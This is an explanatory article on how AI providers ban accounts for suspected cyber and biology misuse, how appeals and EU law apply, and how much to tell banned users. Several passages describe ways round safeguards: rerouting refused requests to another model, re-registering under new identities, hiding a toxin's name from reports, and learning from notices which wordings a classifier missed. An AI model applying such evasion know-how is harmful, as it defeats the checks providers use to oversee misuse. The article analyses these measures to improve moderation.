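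His reply supports the researcher's complaint, but it doesn't establish what happened to this account. Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese news site, reported that OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity led to the flag. The researcher's post about the ban didn't mention the television, and the researcher said in a reply only that the work had involved various program files. A file unrelated to Samsung might have led to the ban. Outsiders can't tell whether a classifier wrongly flagged ordinary analysis or detected something the researcher left out, and the researcher has little information to use in an appeal.

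Other users, including Matt Brown, a consultant at Brown Fine Security, describe restrictions much like log4j's. Brown said they were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He has already used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to examine a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. If specialists move their work to their own computers, the provider loses customers and nobody monitors the work.

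In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that OpenAI closed a paid account after the team tested the security of its own app, and then rejected the appeal. CafeF mentions one user who claims to have received a form-letter rejection in under an hour, and another who claims to have appealed repeatedly and got the account back in about 20 minutes. Nobody has verified these stories, and people who lose appeals have more reason to post than people who win them. If both of CafeF's reports are true, persistence can matter as much as the facts, which would favour an attacker with time to spare over an honest user who accepts the first rejection.

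### Biologists whose intent nobody knows

OpenAI could presumably settle the log4j question by looking at the requests. Anthropic had the requests in five biology cases it published in September 2026, but still could not determine what the researchers wanted. These researchers included the two people working on venoms and toxins, and the virologists whose platform passed requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Another planned bird flu experiments over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic's classifiers had confined that work to its weakest models, so the company estimates that Claude gave only limited, mostly clerical help.

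Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts but writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger, so no journalist can ask them for their side.

Anthropic banned the researchers because their work could lead to vaccines and medicines or to weapons, and because they concealed information about themselves or their work. They hid their location, used automatically generated usernames or, in one case, told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a virus vague in progress reports. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* concludes that this combination was enough for Anthropic to act without knowing the researchers' intent.

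Some of the concealment is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it hardly separates dangerous users from harmless ones. A scientist might also describe unpublished work vaguely to keep it from rivals. Asking Claude to obscure which toxin and which virus a state programme is studying is more worrying, but one such request doesn't establish the user's purpose.

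An appeal might not settle the matter even if the scientist answered honestly, because the scientist might not know the work's real purpose. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's real aim.

The official reason for banning the two toxin researchers was that they had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. This makes the bans easier to defend, since a provider can check where a login came from more easily than it can check a motive. But it also complicates an audit. A reviewer would call the bans correct under the regional rule, but nobody knows whether the researchers were attackers. Reviewers should record separately whether a user broke the regional rule and whether they were an attacker. Otherwise, a provider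 could make its record on biology look better than it is by closing doubtful accounts for regional violations.

The bans also had limited effect on the virologists' platform. Its operator returned within days under new identities, and the scientists who used it kept reaching Claude through partners whose contracts prevent the storage of requests.

### From the notice to restored access

To contest a ban, a wrongly banned user first needs to know which activity led to it. Suppose the provider bans account A-4417 and sends the contractor a notice with only the words "Cyber Abuse". He might guess that his question about an unpatched server was the problem, and write a page about training exercises. If the provider cited the exported mailbox and the login from abroad, he could send his work order and plane ticket instead.

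OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that the company "may notify you with details and reasons" and may reassess its decision if the user appeals. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out a form, and its staff can then investigate further. Users who dispute a warning have to email Anthropic.

The person who handles an appeal should be able to disagree with the original decision, which takes time. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 367 hours a day, or 46 people working eight hours each. This workload makes it tempting to let software reject the weaker appeals. OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that a person reviews appeals, but in *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a forum user claims that a second appeal failed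 instantly. Software might reasonably reject a second appeal that adds nothing to the first, if a person has read the first one properly.

Slow appeals also harm users who were wrongly blocked. Kiến Thức reports that the large providers have published no common deadline for deciding appeals, and Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than usual after a recent launch. A provider could use software to sort appeals by how much harm a mistaken block would do. An appeal from a clinic whose software has stopped working should be reviewed before one from the owner of a day-old free account.

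Meanwhile, the user needs their data. Anthropic allows exports after a ban, but the forum user says that OpenAI's ban left no way to log in and download anything. Google's restrictions on its Gemini assistant can also affect the whole Google account in some cases, according to Kiến Thức, so a person might lose access to their email because of a conversation with Gemini.

When a provider reopens a wrongly blocked account, it should also remove the old flags, because otherwise a few more false ones could raise another alert. It should also return lost credit and re-enable the user's keys. The researchers whom OpenAI mistakenly removed from its trusted-access programme had to apply again.

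### What EU law requires

Parts of this process are legal duties in the EU, mainly under the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Services it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Give clear and specific reasons when it restricts content or closes an account because of content | Hosting services, which store material for their users |
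| DSA, Article 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions | Online platforms, which also spread users' material to the public |
| DSA, Article 23 | Warn people before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal content | Online platforms |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Offer human intervention and a way to contest certain fully automated decisions | Any service that handles personal data under the GDPR |

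Article 17 requires the notice to state the facts behind the decision, the rule that the user broke, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge it. Where the article applies, a label such as "Cyber Abuse" alone would probably not be enough. But the article covers decisions about content that the user provided, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover a ban for a stolen card or a false location.

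Article 23 also requires platforms to judge repeated violations by their number, their share of everything the person posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent. A platform therefore can't rely on a count alone, which would treat a heavy user with a few violations the same as someone who posts little else. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

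These rules don't fit LLM services well because a private conversation with a model is stored but not published. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, and that the official reporting templates don't always suit such a service. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users share, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora, but it doesn't list the API. An EU user who loses an account over a shared chatbot may therefore have clearer rights than a business that loses its API key.

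Search Engine Journal reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search feature averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has four months to meet additional duties, but the designation doesn't by itself give every banned ChatGPT user a right to complain, because Article 20 covers online platforms and not search engines. Anthropic calculated that it was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

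People who lose an internal complaint under the DSA can ask an independent body for a second opinion, which doesn't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes over suspended accounts on six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but none of the six is an LLM service.

The GDPR covers more LLM services because it applies whether or not anything is public. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A ban that stops a freelancer from working could well count, while a casual user who loses a free account would have a weaker case. A provider may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the user, but must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

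A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicks "approve." In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a provider whose reviewers approve nearly every block based on a high score could struggle to show that a person made the decision.

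### Whether detailed reasons help attackers

Providers have a good reason to keep ban notices vague. If 2% of bans are wrong, 98 of every 100 detailed explanations go to people who broke the rules. An attacker who learns that the provider linked ten accounts through one payment card can use ten cards next time. If an attacker sent 50 differently worded requests and the notice lists the 15 that a classifier flagged, the attacker also learns which 35 wordings it missed.

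However, withholding the reasons for a block hides less from attackers than it seems to. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, the attacker needed to know only which requests had passed. An innocent user who has lost their only account can't test requests repeatedly the way a determined attacker can.

A provider can tell a blocked user which activity led to the block without revealing how it detected that activity. If a contractor was blocked over a mailbox he exported on Tuesday, telling him so gives away very little, because he already knows what he exported. He doesn't need the classifier's score, the threshold or the rule that combined his flags. For linked accounts, the notice could say that the provider believes one operator controls several accounts, without naming the card or server that connects them. The provider could disclose that connection later to someone who has proved their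 identity, since an innocent family that shares a card would need to know about the link to explain it.

Audit results can help a provider decide how much to explain to blocked users. A short notice is enough for a group of fake accounts in which reviewers find almost no errors, while a rule that is wrong for 30% of the specialists it flags justifies much more explanation, though cybersecurity is also the field where attackers are best at using what they learn from explanations. Article 17 leaves some room for this judgement. It requires reasons to be only as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow, and it exempts high-volume deceptive commercial content, so providers don't have to give reasons to spam networks.

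### Correcting the rule as well as the account

Granting an appeal helps one person, but the same fault may have affected others who never complained. For example, VentureBeat reports that Anthropic tightened its defences against outside tools that imitate its coding program, Claude Code, to use cheap subscriptions for automated work. An employee then acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some users by mistake and said the company was reversing those bans.

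If the log records which rule and classifier version led to each ban, the provider can search for everyone affected by the same fault. Suppose 60 successful appeals all involve version 12 of the cyber-misuse classifier, which had started to treat users analyzing their own devices as attackers. The provider could run a corrected version on the text behind every ban that version 12 caused, and have people check the accounts the new version would have cleared. Users whose text the provider has already deleted would still have to appeal.

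Reversals should also affect how the provider treats the same user later. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a penetration tester with 12 years of experience reports that OpenAI sent two warnings, lifting the first after the tester explained the work but upholding the second. The story is unverified, and the second warning may have had a different cause. A provider that accepts such an explanation can record it on the account, so that the next reviewer compares new flags with those of other penetration testers. The note should expire after a time, or stop counting if the logins change, because someone who steals the account could otherwise benefit from it.

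Reversed bans are also useful training examples, because the classifier got those cases wrong. But if an attacker wins an appeal with a false story, training on that reversal would teach the classifier to allow similar attacks. The provider can limit this risk by training only on reversals that reviewers confirmed with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a client's authorisation for a test. It should also add wrongful bans found in the random audit. Otherwise the classifier would learn mostly from users who knew how to appeal, and would keep making the same mistakes about those who didn't.
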